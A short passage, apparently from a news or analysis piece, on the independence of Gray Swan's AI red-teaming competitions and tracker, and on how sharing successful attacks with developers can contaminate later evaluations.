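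Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker's public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its competitions are less independent of developers, several of which sponsored the events and helped design scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, to help it improve its defences. If a developer trains on those attacks, replaying them later is a test from inside the loop, even though outsiders wrote them. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold regular competitions with new scenarios and the latest models to keep the attacks current.
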